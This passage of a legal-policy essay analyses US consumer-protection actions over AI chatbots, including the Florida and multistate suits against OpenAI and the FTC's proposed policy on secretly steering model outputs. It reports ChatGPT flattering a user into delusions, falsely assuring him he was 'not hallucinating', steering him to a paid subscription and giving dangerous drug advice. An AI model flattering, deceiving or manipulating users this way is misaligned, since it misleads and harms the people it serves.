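An alarm from Evolv's scanner and a result from Workado's detector are also machine judgments that people act on. A student could be expelled over the result "An AI probably wrote this essay." The FTC could perhaps have argued that each wrong result misled the lecturer who read it, but it challenged the 98 percent figure instead, which let it build the case around one number. That protects people who bought the detector but does little for a student whose essay is wrongly flagged, since the student bought nothing and saw no advertisement.

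A regulator could handle Pellworth's case in the same way. If a developer advertised its assistant as 98 percent accurate about local contractors, the regulator could test it on a thousand of them, and the four invented lawsuits would count as one error among many. The homeowner might eventually benefit from a more honest advertisement, but Pellworth would get nothing from the case.

All four companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC was right. Under the FTC Act, once the Commission has won a contested order against a practice, it can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing, but a settlement doesn't give it that power. The Commission can also change its mind, as it did about Rytr.

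It was confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency had already looked into OpenAI in 2023, when, the Washington Post reported, it asked the company for records of complaints that ChatGPT made false or disparaging statements about people. Those complaints are much closer to Pellworth's problem than anything in the four settled cases. But investigations can end without charges, and opening one doesn't establish that anybody broke the law.

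### Error rates and flattery

Texas settled with Pieces Technologies in September 2024. The company's software summarises patients' records for hospital staff, and a summary might say how well someone is recovering. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The state's investigators thought this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures if it kept advertising them.

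The explanation is useful because the rate depends on which errors someone judges to be severe. If a company finds 40 errors in 100,000 summaries and calls one of them severe, its rate is 1 in 100,000. Calling ten of them severe would raise the rate to 10 in 100,000 for the same summaries. A hospital can't tell what the advertised figure means without knowing how the company defines "severe".

In December 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot outputs, roughly meaning answers that flatter users or lead them to believe false things. They demanded more quality control and other safeguards, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025), a press release from the Iowa Attorney General that lists the signatories.

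The letter shows that the states were already thinking about flattery before they sued, though it made no charges itself. Its signatories included Florida and five of the eight states that sued OpenAI together ten months later: Iowa, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana and West Virginia. Florida's lawyers had therefore probably thought of flattery before they left it off their list of false statements.

### Florida's list of deceptive claims

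Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Attorney General James Uthmeier called the case the "first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit" against them and said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings. The complaint has ten counts, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Count III, for deceptive practices, and Count IX, for fraudulent misrepresentation, bear most directly on false statements.

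Count III applies a test very close to the FTC's. Florida accuses OpenAI and Altman of falsely representing that

- ChatGPT is safe, and safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission;
- ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks;
- ChatGPT has human characteristics;
- OpenAI puts ChatGPT through adequate safety testing.

It also accuses them of failing to warn people about ChatGPT's dangers, particularly to children.

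ChatGPT's bad answers are evidence for most of these charges, but none of the charges treats an answer as the false statement itself. In this advertised-service route to liability, the answers help show that the product is not safe or capable, that OpenAI knew this, and that users needed a warning.

The charge about human characteristics works differently, because Florida says in Count III that OpenAI made that claim "through its use of first-person pronouns, emotive language" and similar features. To accept this, a court would have to treat ChatGPT's words as OpenAI's representation. Count I, for unfair practices, makes the same allegation by accusing OpenAI of designing a product that "falsely represents itself" as having human emotions. A court could accept that version without deciding that OpenAI had said anything, since designing the product would be the company's own act.

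*Garcia* offers some support for that step. Judge Conway let a claim under the same Florida statute go ahead where characters had denied being chatbots. But an outright denial is far more misleading than the word "I". Automated phone menus have used phrases like "I'm sorry, I didn't catch that" for decades without convincing callers that a person was listening. Florida's argument is stronger for young users, who may understand less about what they are talking to, and where it cites particular answers. In one, according to the state, ChatGPT told a user that it was nearing sentience.

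A win for Florida on this point would help establish that a developer is answerable for its model's words, but not that a model's judgments are statements of fact, because whether ChatGPT has emotions is a question about ChatGPT itself. An opinion about something else, such as "I'd avoid them," raises the harder question of what a reader should infer from it.

Count IX is narrower. It cites OpenAI's statements that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and that safety is core to its mission, but none of the model's answers. Florida alleges that Floridians relied on those statements when deciding whether to use ChatGPT. Fraud normally requires knowledge or recklessness, which is much easier to allege about a company's slogan than about a model's answer that no employee had read. Even for the slogans, Florida alleges only that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe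 for teenagers, and "should have known" describes carelessness rather than fraud.

### Advice and flattery in the Florida complaint

Several of the answers Florida describes would be good candidates for separate charges. ChatGPT told someone who wanted help with a tax return, "You do NOT need a CPA" (certified public accountant). Sam Nelson, a teenager in Texas, died after ChatGPT advised that it was safe to combine the supplement kratom with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. In a study of medical advice from AI systems, two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

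All these answers have more factual content than a bare "I'd avoid them". Whether two drugs are safe together is a matter of pharmacology. Advising someone to lie down implies that the symptoms are not an emergency. "You do NOT need a CPA" is a recommendation, but anyone who follows it is assuming that ChatGPT's help is good enough.

Florida's main example of flattery is Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had not finished high school. Over several weeks, ChatGPT persuaded him that his ideas about mathematics were a historic discovery. "You've just pierced the veil," it told him. When he asked whether this was role-play, it replied that he was "not hallucinating this". It later said that his work had broken modern cryptography and that a security agency was probably watching him. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, examined the chats and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks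 in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

"You've just pierced the veil" is too grand and vague to be a statement of fact, though Brooks took it seriously. The reassurance is different, because he had asked a direct question and received a false answer. One of ChatGPT's claims also concerned OpenAI's own product. According to Florida, it told Brooks that he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory properly, and he bought one immediately. The judgment that Brooks had a theory worth developing led directly to a payment to the developer, whereas a judgment about Pellworth affects the purchase of a roof.

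Florida could still rely on this conversation as a deceptive representation. Count III begins by repeating all of the state's factual allegations, and the word "including" introduces its list, so the list isn't meant to be complete. Brooks is Canadian, which would be an obstacle because the statute is meant to protect Floridians, but presumably some people in Florida have had similar conversations.

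Florida also quotes OpenAI's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", using it as evidence that OpenAI had been careless about safety. The state could instead have used it to argue that the praise was an opinion not honestly held, but it would then have had to explain whose opinion it was.

### Why charge the marketing?

Marketing claims are probably easier to prove false than ChatGPT's answers, because every reader sees the same advertisement and the company's employees approved it. A case based on marketing also avoids the long disputes over the First Amendment and Section 230 that a case based on the answers would cause.

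Charging ChatGPT's answers as deceptive could let Florida seek very large penalties. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" includes conduct that the company should have known was deceptive. If a court counted each misleading conversation as a violation, the maximum penalty for a thousand conversations would be $10 million, and ChatGPT has millions of users in the state.

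Florida can also challenge flattery without calling it a false statement. Under the Florida statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Count I applies this test to features that encourage "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use". A court deciding that count would ask whether building a flattering assistant injures people and whether they could have protected themselves. It would not have to decide whether "You've just pierced the veil" was fact, opinion or puffery. This approach seems to fit pure flattery better than deception law does, because the harm comes more from weeks of agreement than from any one false sentence.

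Florida calls sycophancy a "feature" that OpenAI designed to manipulate users. OpenAI's explanation in 2025 was that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. This is a familiar problem with preference training, in which a model learns to agree because people like agreeable answers. OpenAI may have been careless in failing to prevent this, but that is a different accusation from designing it deliberately. Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT answered "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is weak evidence because many ordinary questions deserve a "yes", and the ratio doesn't show how often that answer was wrong.

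The puffery and opinion doctrines may matter a good deal in Florida's case against OpenAI, even though no judgment by ChatGPT is at issue, because Florida is challenging the company's own slogans. Florida has to prove that ChatGPT is not "safe" or "reliable", and OpenAI can reply that these words, unlike the number Workado promised, are too general to be false. That reply has a good chance of working for the statement that safety is core to OpenAI's mission, and perhaps for Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". OpenAI's claims about safety testing are much less vague. Florida alleges that the company cut months of testing for GPT-4o to one week so that it could launch a day before a Google product, and a court could establish whether that happened.

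EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, also reads the case as one about marketing. It summarises part of the requested relief as stopping OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. But Florida's request is broader than that. The state asks the court to forbid all the practices it describes, which could include ChatGPT's use of emotional language.

### The later state suits

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated the suits and use the same lawyers, and that the complaints contain large identical passages. The complaints are therefore not independent assessments of the evidence. The rulings could still differ, because each court will apply its own state's statute.

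The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. A parallel charge is that it falsely called ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". The announcements also focus on safety. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, the Arizona Attorney General accuses OpenAI of deceiving Arizonans about ChatGPT's safety. West Virginia alleges that OpenAI misled the public into believing that ChatGPT puts safety first, according to *AG McCuskey Sues Makers Of ChatGPT For Violating Consumer Protection Laws* (Schulz, 2026).

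Bad advice appears in these suits much as it does in Florida's. Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions even though ChatGPT had given false medical advice and encouraged self-harm (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). On that theory, the advice is a danger OpenAI should have warned about. Bernard and Hendrix also mention poor tax advice among the harms.

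The states treat flattery as manipulation. They claim that ChatGPT is designed to be agreeable to earn users' trust and then reinforces their delusions, according to Novak Jones (2026), in *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*. Bernard and Hendrix describe the sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as the states' evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. That claim concerns OpenAI's reasons for the design, and it could succeed even if every compliment was pure opinion. Bernard and Hendrix organize their account by theme rather than by count, so it doesn't show whether any of the eight states also lists a particular answer as a false statement.

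Texas filed its own suit against OpenAI and Altman in October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a consumer-protection case alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. California sued in November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). California's suit brought the number of states suing OpenAI to eleven.

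### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded to the eight states by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Users under 18 need a parent's permission, and their version is supposed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual content. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said OpenAI wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

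OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for things like learning and building skills, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures are compatible with the states' allegations, because the states are worried about the teenagers who use it heavily. If 95 teenagers used ChatGPT for five minutes a day and five used it for three hours, the average would still be just under 14 minutes.

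None of this addresses whether ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's statements. OpenAI had little reason to raise the point because the states were mainly attacking its marketing. Apparently no court had ruled on any of these states' deception claims by early December 2026. The closest ruling is still *Garcia*, a preliminary decision in a case that later settled.

### A charge that would test the question

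A state that wanted to test whether a generated judgment can be a deceptive representation would have to identify a particular answer, plead that the developer made it, and show what false fact a reasonable user would take from it. Brooks's subscription would be a strong test case because ChatGPT's answer contained a false factual reassurance, OpenAI offered the assistant directly to the public, and he paid OpenAI because of what ChatGPT told him. The advice about the accountant would be harder to challenge because the state would need to prove that "You do NOT need a CPA" implies something about ChatGPT's competence.

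"I'd avoid them" would be harder still to challenge. A state would have to argue that the answer implied evidence against Pellworth when the system had none, and none of the FTC's four settled cases or Florida's listed charges relies on that kind of implication. That doesn't make such an answer lawful, because regulators choose cases they expect to win, and as long as companies advertise their assistants as safe, accurate and expert, there will usually be an easier case to bring. Missouri's attorney general has come closest to challenging a judgment itself, in letters about how chatbots ranked presidents, but those letters were not charges either.

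## Can steering a model's judgments be a deceptive practice?

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how chatbots had ranked American presidents. A year later the FTC proposed a policy on *steering*, the practice of deliberately shaping a model's outputs toward a chosen objective through training, instructions or filters. Bailey complained mainly about an opinion that Missouri's lawyers thought plainly wrong. The FTC's theory is more promising because it concerns what a company led its users to expect. In principle, the agency could win without proving that any opinion was wrong.

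### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

A free-speech non-profit gave six chatbots the prompt "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically in regards to antisemitism." Bailey (2025) wrote to Microsoft that three of them, including its Copilot, had ranked Donald Trump last and that one had refused to answer. Bailey cited Trump's decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords and Trump's Jewish relatives, and asked how a chatbot trained on objective facts could reach that result.

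The legal theory relies on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, the state's consumer-protection law. Bailey suspected that Microsoft's representations to Missouri consumers about its services were "factually inaccurate". On this view, the companies want people to believe that their chatbots gather facts from the web and pass them on without distortion, and the ranking is evidence that this claim about the chatbots is false. But the letter doesn't quote any advertisement or other statement in which Microsoft made the claim.

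This ranking also seems to be weak evidence, because a request to rank people "from best to worst" asks for an opinion. Someone who puts great weight on the embassy move will place Trump near the top. Someone who cares more about presidents' public remarks, or about how many antisemitic incidents occurred during their terms, may rank them differently on the same facts. The law firm ZwillGen makes a similar point about the lists several models gave in answer to the same question. The models agreed more at the top than further down, and ZwillGen considers none of the lists wrong or objectively best.

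Bailey's best reply would be that somebody had rigged the ranking. In his letter, he first asks whether Microsoft ever had a policy of designing its algorithms to disfavour people for their politics, including by selecting facts for reasons other than accuracy. If Microsoft had such a policy and had advertised a neutral chatbot, Missouri would have a respectable deception case whichever president came last. Bailey's second question is only whether the algorithms disfavour anyone *in practice* because of politics. A "yes" would prove much less, since a chatbot can pick up a slant from its training text without anyone at the company wanting one. Three chatbots agreeing about Trump doesn't show a policy either, as they were presumably trained on much the same public writing.

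In the letter, Bailey also demanded documents explaining the "rationale, training data, weighting, or algorithmic design" behind Trump's position. There may be no such rationale, because the model could have ranked Trump without anyone deciding where he should come. Bailey also suggested that Microsoft might lose the immunity that federal law gives to "neutral publishers" if its answers are biased. This seems to refer to Section 230, which doesn't require neutrality.

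Bailey's office asked for voluntary responses within about 30 days. No lawsuit or published finding appears to have followed, so no court has tested the theory. The letter contains no complaint about the chatbot that refused to answer.

### Where the FTC's proposal came from

The White House ordered the FTC to write its policy. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, told the FTC to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The order named Colorado's AI law as an example, so the FTC was given its conclusion about state law before it wrote the argument. An earlier order, Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, had barred federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

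The FTC (2026) announced the proposal on 1 July 2026 after a 2–0 vote and published it in the Federal Register on 7 July (91 Fed. Reg. 41638). It received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

Even a final version of the policy statement would not be legally binding. It would explain how the FTC reads the law, but the agency would still have to prove deception in each case under its usual three-part test. Three advocacy groups make this point in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), and add that courts now interpret ambiguous statutes for themselves. The statement could still have a considerable effect, because an FTC investigation is expensive and a cautious developer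 may prefer to retrain its model rather than risk one.

### The promise of the best possible output

The FTC first argues that AI companies have told consumers, "explicitly and implicitly", that an assistant will try to give the best answer its technology and budget allow. As evidence, the proposal quotes marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including "Meet your thinking partner" and descriptions of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

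Sayyed replies that much of this is puffery, since a slogan about a thinking partner promises very little. Sayyed's procedural objection is harder to answer. Under the Deception Statement, the Commission can infer an implied claim from an advertisement alone only if the claim is reasonably clear on its face. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a survey or a test of how people understand the advertisement. The proposal instead combines different companies' slogans into one promise for the whole industry. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises, and that developers compete on such differences.

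The trade group ACT adds that reasonable expectations depend on a product's purpose, audience and disclosures. A homeowner using a roofing marketplace's assistant may well guess that it favors the marketplace's members, but would have no reason to suspect such favoritism from a general-purpose assistant.

The FTC could meet these objections by arguing that the companies' advertising makes a narrower promise. A reasonable person could take "safe, accurate, and secure" to mean that the company isn't secretly working against the user's request, though few would read it as a guarantee of the best possible answer to everything. The narrower promise would cover most of the steering that worries the FTC. A survey could test whether people understand each company's advertising this way, but the proposal doesn't cite one.

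Sayyed makes a related complaint about materiality, accepting that consumers may care about undisclosed agendas but wanting the FTC to prove that they do. The Deception Statement promises "special caution" over whether some implied claims matter to consumers, whereas the proposal presumes that this one does. The Deception Statement also says the FTC will look closely before bringing a case over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because competition tends to keep their sellers honest. Many AI services are cheap, and reviewers compare them constantly. But the FTC has the stronger argument on materiality, since a hidden objective may affect only a few subjects and a user could go for months without noticing it.

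### The evidence about trust

As evidence that people rely on AI, the proposal cites a finding that consumers accept its outputs without further fact-checking "over 90% of the time" (quoted in Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*). The NCLC (2026), a consumer-law group, traced the figure to a Forbes article about an Anthropic study in which 91% of users didn't fact-check what they received. The researchers could track only 11 of the 24 behaviours that Anthropic associates with careful use, and they couldn't see what people did outside the chat. A homeowner who read "I'd avoid them", closed the window and phoned three of Pellworth's past customers would have counted as someone who didn't check.

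The NCLC also cites a 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 76% of Americans said they could trust AI hardly ever or only some of the time, while 21% said they could trust it most or almost all of the time. This qualifies the 91% figure but doesn't refute the FTC's theory, because people may distrust an assistant for making mistakes and still assume the mistakes are unintentional.

Neither number measures what users think a developer trained its model to do. Sayyed notes that people who rely on AI may expect it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The proposal concedes that systems "are likely to simultaneously pursue multiple objectives" and that consumers often expect this. A better survey would describe one hidden objective, such as favouring a paying contractor, and ask users whether they had expected it and whether knowing about it would have changed what they did.

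### What counts as steering

In the FTC's view, a company may deceive people if it steers a model's outputs toward objectives they did not ask for and would not expect. Its main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices". Spencer Fane lists two more examples from the proposal, which are building in "equity" goals and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. Wanting to satisfy a state law or calm public criticism does not excuse the steering.

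Sayyed observes that the proposal's only evidence that companies are secretly training models to distort facts is a news report about one employee's remarks. But the proposal's principle would apply well beyond politics. The table shows how it might apply if an assistant said "I'd avoid them" about Pellworth, invented the four lawsuits, or refused to judge the firm.

| What lay behind the answer | Would the FTC's theory reach it? |
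|---|---|
| A hidden instruction favoured a rival that pays the marketplace | Yes, though ordinary law on undisclosed payments is simpler |
| The developer secretly trained the model to mark down non-union roofers | Yes, and this is closest to the FTC's own examples |
| The model invented the four lawsuits by accident | No, unless the company had misrepresented how reliable it was |
| Raters preferred blunt answers, which made the model harsher about everyone | Unclear, because the developer chose the method but not the result |
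| A hidden rule forbade criticism of local firms, so the assistant said it couldn't judge | Probably, because the answer concealed the rule |

The theory can therefore cover a mild answer that a developer deliberately softened, but not a false and damaging accusation that no one intended. This distinction makes more sense as a way to stop companies from betraying their users' trust than as a way to ensure accuracy. Sayyed, who is critical of much else, calls the exclusion of hallucinations a sensible limit. Without a similar limit, the FTC could treat every wrong answer as a possible violation.

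But the boundary will be hard to apply to training. If a developer rewards confident answers over "I don't know" because customers like them, the model will probably invent more lawsuits. Each one is a hallucination, but the developer deliberately chose the reward that made them more common. Flattery presents the same difficulty. ZwillGen gives the example of a developer that fine-tunes its model to avoid it. Users might call the change a betrayal or an improvement, depending on whether "what users expect" means what they enjoy or what would help them.

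### Refusals and the choice of examples

According to Sayyed, a footnote in the proposal exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect, as well as limits imposed for cybersecurity, without explaining why these are not deceptive. Sayyed objects that an undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from their objective "in the same formal sense" as an answer that reflects a hidden equity goal.

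People usually notice a refusal. A homeowner who reads "I don't comment on individual firms" knows that they still need advice, whereas someone who receives a quietly altered recommendation thinks they already have it. This is a fairly good reason to treat refusals differently from altered recommendations, although it isn't the FTC's. But an exemption for visible refusals would have to cover every subject. It would apply to an assistant that openly declined to rank presidents, but not to one that gave evasive answers about them while appearing to answer fully.

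The choice of examples is harder to defend. CyberScoop found more than half a dozen footnotes in the FTC's proposal that mention Anthropic, many of them presented as examples of ideological bias. The proposal doesn't mention that Elon Musk has publicly admitted to intervening when Grok's answers upset him. An owner who changes a chatbot's answers to match their own politics is a much clearer case of steering than most of what the FTC describes. xAI could argue that users knew about the interventions if they were public enough, but the FTC should at least have considered the case.

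### Deception without a right answer

Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) describes the proposal as aimed at companies that steer a model's output away from a correct answer. A ranking of presidents or a view on Pellworth has no correct answer to steer away from, which is Sayyed's main objection to applying the policy to evaluative statements. Three Cato Institute scholars quoted in CyberScoop likewise think it absurd to judge a model's accuracy the way the FTC judges medical claims for dietary supplements.

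Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF go further and doubt that "accuracy" means anything for a language model as a whole. Individual claims in an answer can be right or wrong, but they say a language model is accurate in the strict technical sense if it matches the statistical patterns of its training text, which include plenty of falsehoods. Turning such a model into a useful assistant takes preference training, which requires choices about what makes a good answer. So there is no unaltered version of the model that the FTC could tell developers to restore.

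The best reply is that a hidden objective can be deceptive even when every possible answer is defensible. The FTC's case against LendEDU, for example, didn't depend on which lender was best. An investigator could test for steering by asking an assistant to recommend a roofer 1,000 times with a hidden instruction and 1,000 times without it. If the assistant recommends one roofer, Pellworth, 600 times without the instruction and 50 times with it, the instruction has a large effect, regardless of how good Pellworth is.

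This comparison works well for instructions and filters, because a company can remove them. It is much harder to make for training, because the investigator might need a second model that differed in only one respect. The company's internal records would probably be better evidence, particularly a training guideline that stated the objective. With either kind of evidence, the FTC would still have to prove that the company had promised something different.

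### When correcting bias makes a model more accurate

According to the FTC, companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses could violate Section 5 (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). The NCLC replies that correcting bias makes AI systems more accurate. Models learn from historical data, and if past decisions or incomplete records distorted that data, an uncorrected model will reproduce the distortion.

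Suppose that two districts have 100 roofers each, and that ten in each district cheat their customers. Inspectors visit the first district more often, so they catch eight cheats there and only four in the second. A model that learned from the inspection records would wrongly treat roofers in the first district as twice as likely to cheat. Correcting for the uneven inspections makes the model's warnings more accurate. Now suppose instead that the first district has ten cheats and the second has five, and that the records show this correctly. A developer that forces the model to warn about both districts equally makes it less accurate, perhaps for a good reason.

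The FTC's example of correcting historical injustices "in the facts" seems to describe the second case, while most of the NCLC's argument is about the first, so both can be right. But the proposal doesn't clearly separate the two cases, and a developer reading it might abandon useful testing to be safe. Two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Michael Lawler, asked the FTC how it would keep work against discrimination permissible. The FTC could help a good deal by saying in the final statement that fixing errors in data isn't steering.

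EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) makes a different argument, based on what consumers expect. It argues that consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so they shouldn't be surprised when a developer adjusts its model to comply. EPIC also cites the FTC's own case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial-recognition software, in which the agency blamed the company for failing to test whether the software's matches were accurate. The Commission said the harm fell especially on Black, Asian, Latino and women consumers.

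The FTC could answer that a lender or an employer who expects lawful conduct in general still doesn't know how the law has changed a particular score. That seems right for a business customer that bought the system for its predictions. It is less persuasive for the person being scored, who has little reason to feel deceived by lawful treatment.

### Who decides which views are distortions?

A federal accuracy policy could become a way to control what AI systems say about politics. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. The government would declare that newspapers claim to report the truth, then require any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. The groups argue that nobody would call that simple consumer protection.

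The groups also object to the policy's origin. The proposal implements one executive order and builds on another that lists "critical race theory" and "systemic racism" among the ideas the administration opposes. The government has wide freedom to choose the models it buys, but the groups argue that it can't use Section 5 to impose the same preferences on everyone else. A later Commission could use this policy against a model's answers on vaccines or climate. The groups quote the Supreme Court's statement in *Moody* that it isn't the government's job "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased".

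The economic think tank ICLE shares part of this concern. It says that by addressing ideological distortion, the proposal appears to reach beyond marketing into speech that may get the strongest constitutional protection. TechFreedom (2026) argues that the FTC has generally avoided First Amendment trouble by limiting its deception cases to commercial speech. The ACLU (2026) is more cautious about AI in general, noting that only some uses of models count as protected speech.

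Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and not editorial judgments. The strength of that answer depends on what the developer promised. If a newspaper advertises that restaurants never pay for its reviews when they do, the government can punish the advertisement without deciding whether the food was good. But the government could disprove a newspaper's claim to seek the truth only by judging its journalism. "Truth-seeking AI companion" is much closer to the second claim. The FTC could test a claim such as "We don't train our model to favour any political party."

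America First Legal, a conservative group, urged the Commission to adopt the proposed policy "in full". According to CyberScoop, the group said reasonable consumers would not expect an AI system to take "overwhelmingly liberal positions". Many would probably be equally surprised by overwhelmingly conservative ones. A policy that treated both the same would be far easier to defend than one whose examples all run in the same political direction. It would still raise a First Amendment question, because someone at the FTC would have to decide which positions count as liberal.

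### What a company would have to disclose

The proposal allows steering if companies tell consumers about it, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), another law firm's analysis, emphasises. A company could avoid liability by disclosing clearly that its system is designed to "prioritize certain objectives over what users request and otherwise expect". A line deep in the terms of use isn't enough, and the disclosure has to be more prominent and persistent when the objective is more surprising.

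A marketplace might show the notice "We recommend only contractors who list with us" beside its advice on roofers. That states a fact about the product, whereas "This assistant puts ideology ahead of accuracy" would require the company to accept someone else's criticism of its values. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer*, the government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. Both Sayyed and the three advocacy groups doubt that the government could compel the second kind of notice. Sayyed would fix this by saying expressly that an accurate, factual description is enough.

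Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest several alternatives, including short standardised summaries of a model and publication of its system prompt, the hidden instructions it is given. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants favoured some openness about system prompts. Because these instructions already exist, the company wouldn't have to write a new statement admitting that it steers the model. Publication would expose the marketplace that told its assistant to favour a rival, but it might not reveal a preference that the developer had trained into the model, because the prompt might not mention it.

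The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, would go further and have Congress require companies to publish the specifications for how they intend their models to behave. It argues that the government shouldn't set a model's "ideological dial" but that people "deserve to know where the dial is set". Mandatory disclosure is probably the best answer to the charge of viewpoint control, and it doesn't require the government to determine which answers are accurate. But it would take a statute, which the FTC can't enact.

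### Undisclosed foreign influence

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security think tank, calls the proposal "an important step" in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), but wants it to cover foreign propaganda that reaches models through training data and search results. FDD found that American models rely too heavily on state-aligned media when they answer questions about international conflicts. State outlets publish a great deal and don't charge readers, so their work reaches models more often.

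FDD wants AI companies to tell users when an answer draws heavily on material from a hostile government. It compares this to the FTC's rule that people who endorse a product must reveal hidden connections to its seller. The comparison is imperfect because a paid reviewer conceals their own connection, while a developer may have no connection to a foreign newspaper its model used. The developer's conduct looks more like poor quality control than the deliberate steering that the proposal is about. FDD would have a stronger deception case against a company that promised carefully vetted sources but hadn't vetted them. FDD's other suggestion, that developers keep records of their main sources to support the accuracy claims they already make, fits existing law better.

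FDD's support has limits. Leah Siskind, one of its senior fellows, told CyberScoop that the FTC seemed to be stretching Section 5 "well beyond its traditional role" to make up for Congress's failure to regulate AI.

### Would Section 5 override state law?

The FTC argues that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5 and is therefore *preempted*, or invalid. Its example is Colorado, whose original law imposed broad duties on AI companies to avoid outputs that could disadvantage protected groups. Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed those rules. The FTC says the revised law raises similar concerns because it may make developers liable when customers use their products in ways that produce discriminatory outcomes. A developer might alter its model's outputs to reduce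 that risk, and on the FTC's theory the altered outputs would deceive users who hadn't been told.

Sayyed answers that the developer can obey Colorado's law and tell its users that it is doing so. Deception comes from a mismatch between what a company says and what it does, and disclosure removes the mismatch. If a state barred an assistant from considering a contractor's neighbourhood, for instance, a notice saying so would satisfy both the state and federal governments. Steptoe reads the proposal as allowing this approach. The NCLC adds that the Commission hasn't identified any state law that requires deception.

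Federal law can also displace a state law that merely obstructs Congress's aims. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could rely on this rule by arguing that state laws push developers into changes too complicated to disclose fully. This is the best version of the argument, but it applies too broadly. Developers change their models for many reasons that they can't fully explain to users. If a simple notice is enough for those changes, it should be enough for changes made to comply with Colorado law.

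The Commission also has a weak claim to decide the matter. Courts determine whether federal law displaces state law, and under *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) they give limited weight to views on preemption that an agency announces outside formal rulemaking. The FTC invited comments this time, which BCLP calls a "curious step" for a policy statement, but it didn't follow the procedure that Congress requires for binding rules on deceptive practices. Preemption is the weakest part of the proposal. Without it, the proposal would still make the modest point that complying with a state law doesn't excuse a company that deceives people. Sayyed and the three advocacy groups all accept that point.

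### When the FTC challenges a professional judgment

Outside AI, the FTC has challenged evaluative statements more directly. In *FTC v. WPATH* (2026), its case against the World Professional Association for Transgender Health, the agency alleges that professional judgments such as "medically necessary" are deceptive. That claim doesn't depend on a theory of hidden steering, because the judgment itself is the alleged misrepresentation.

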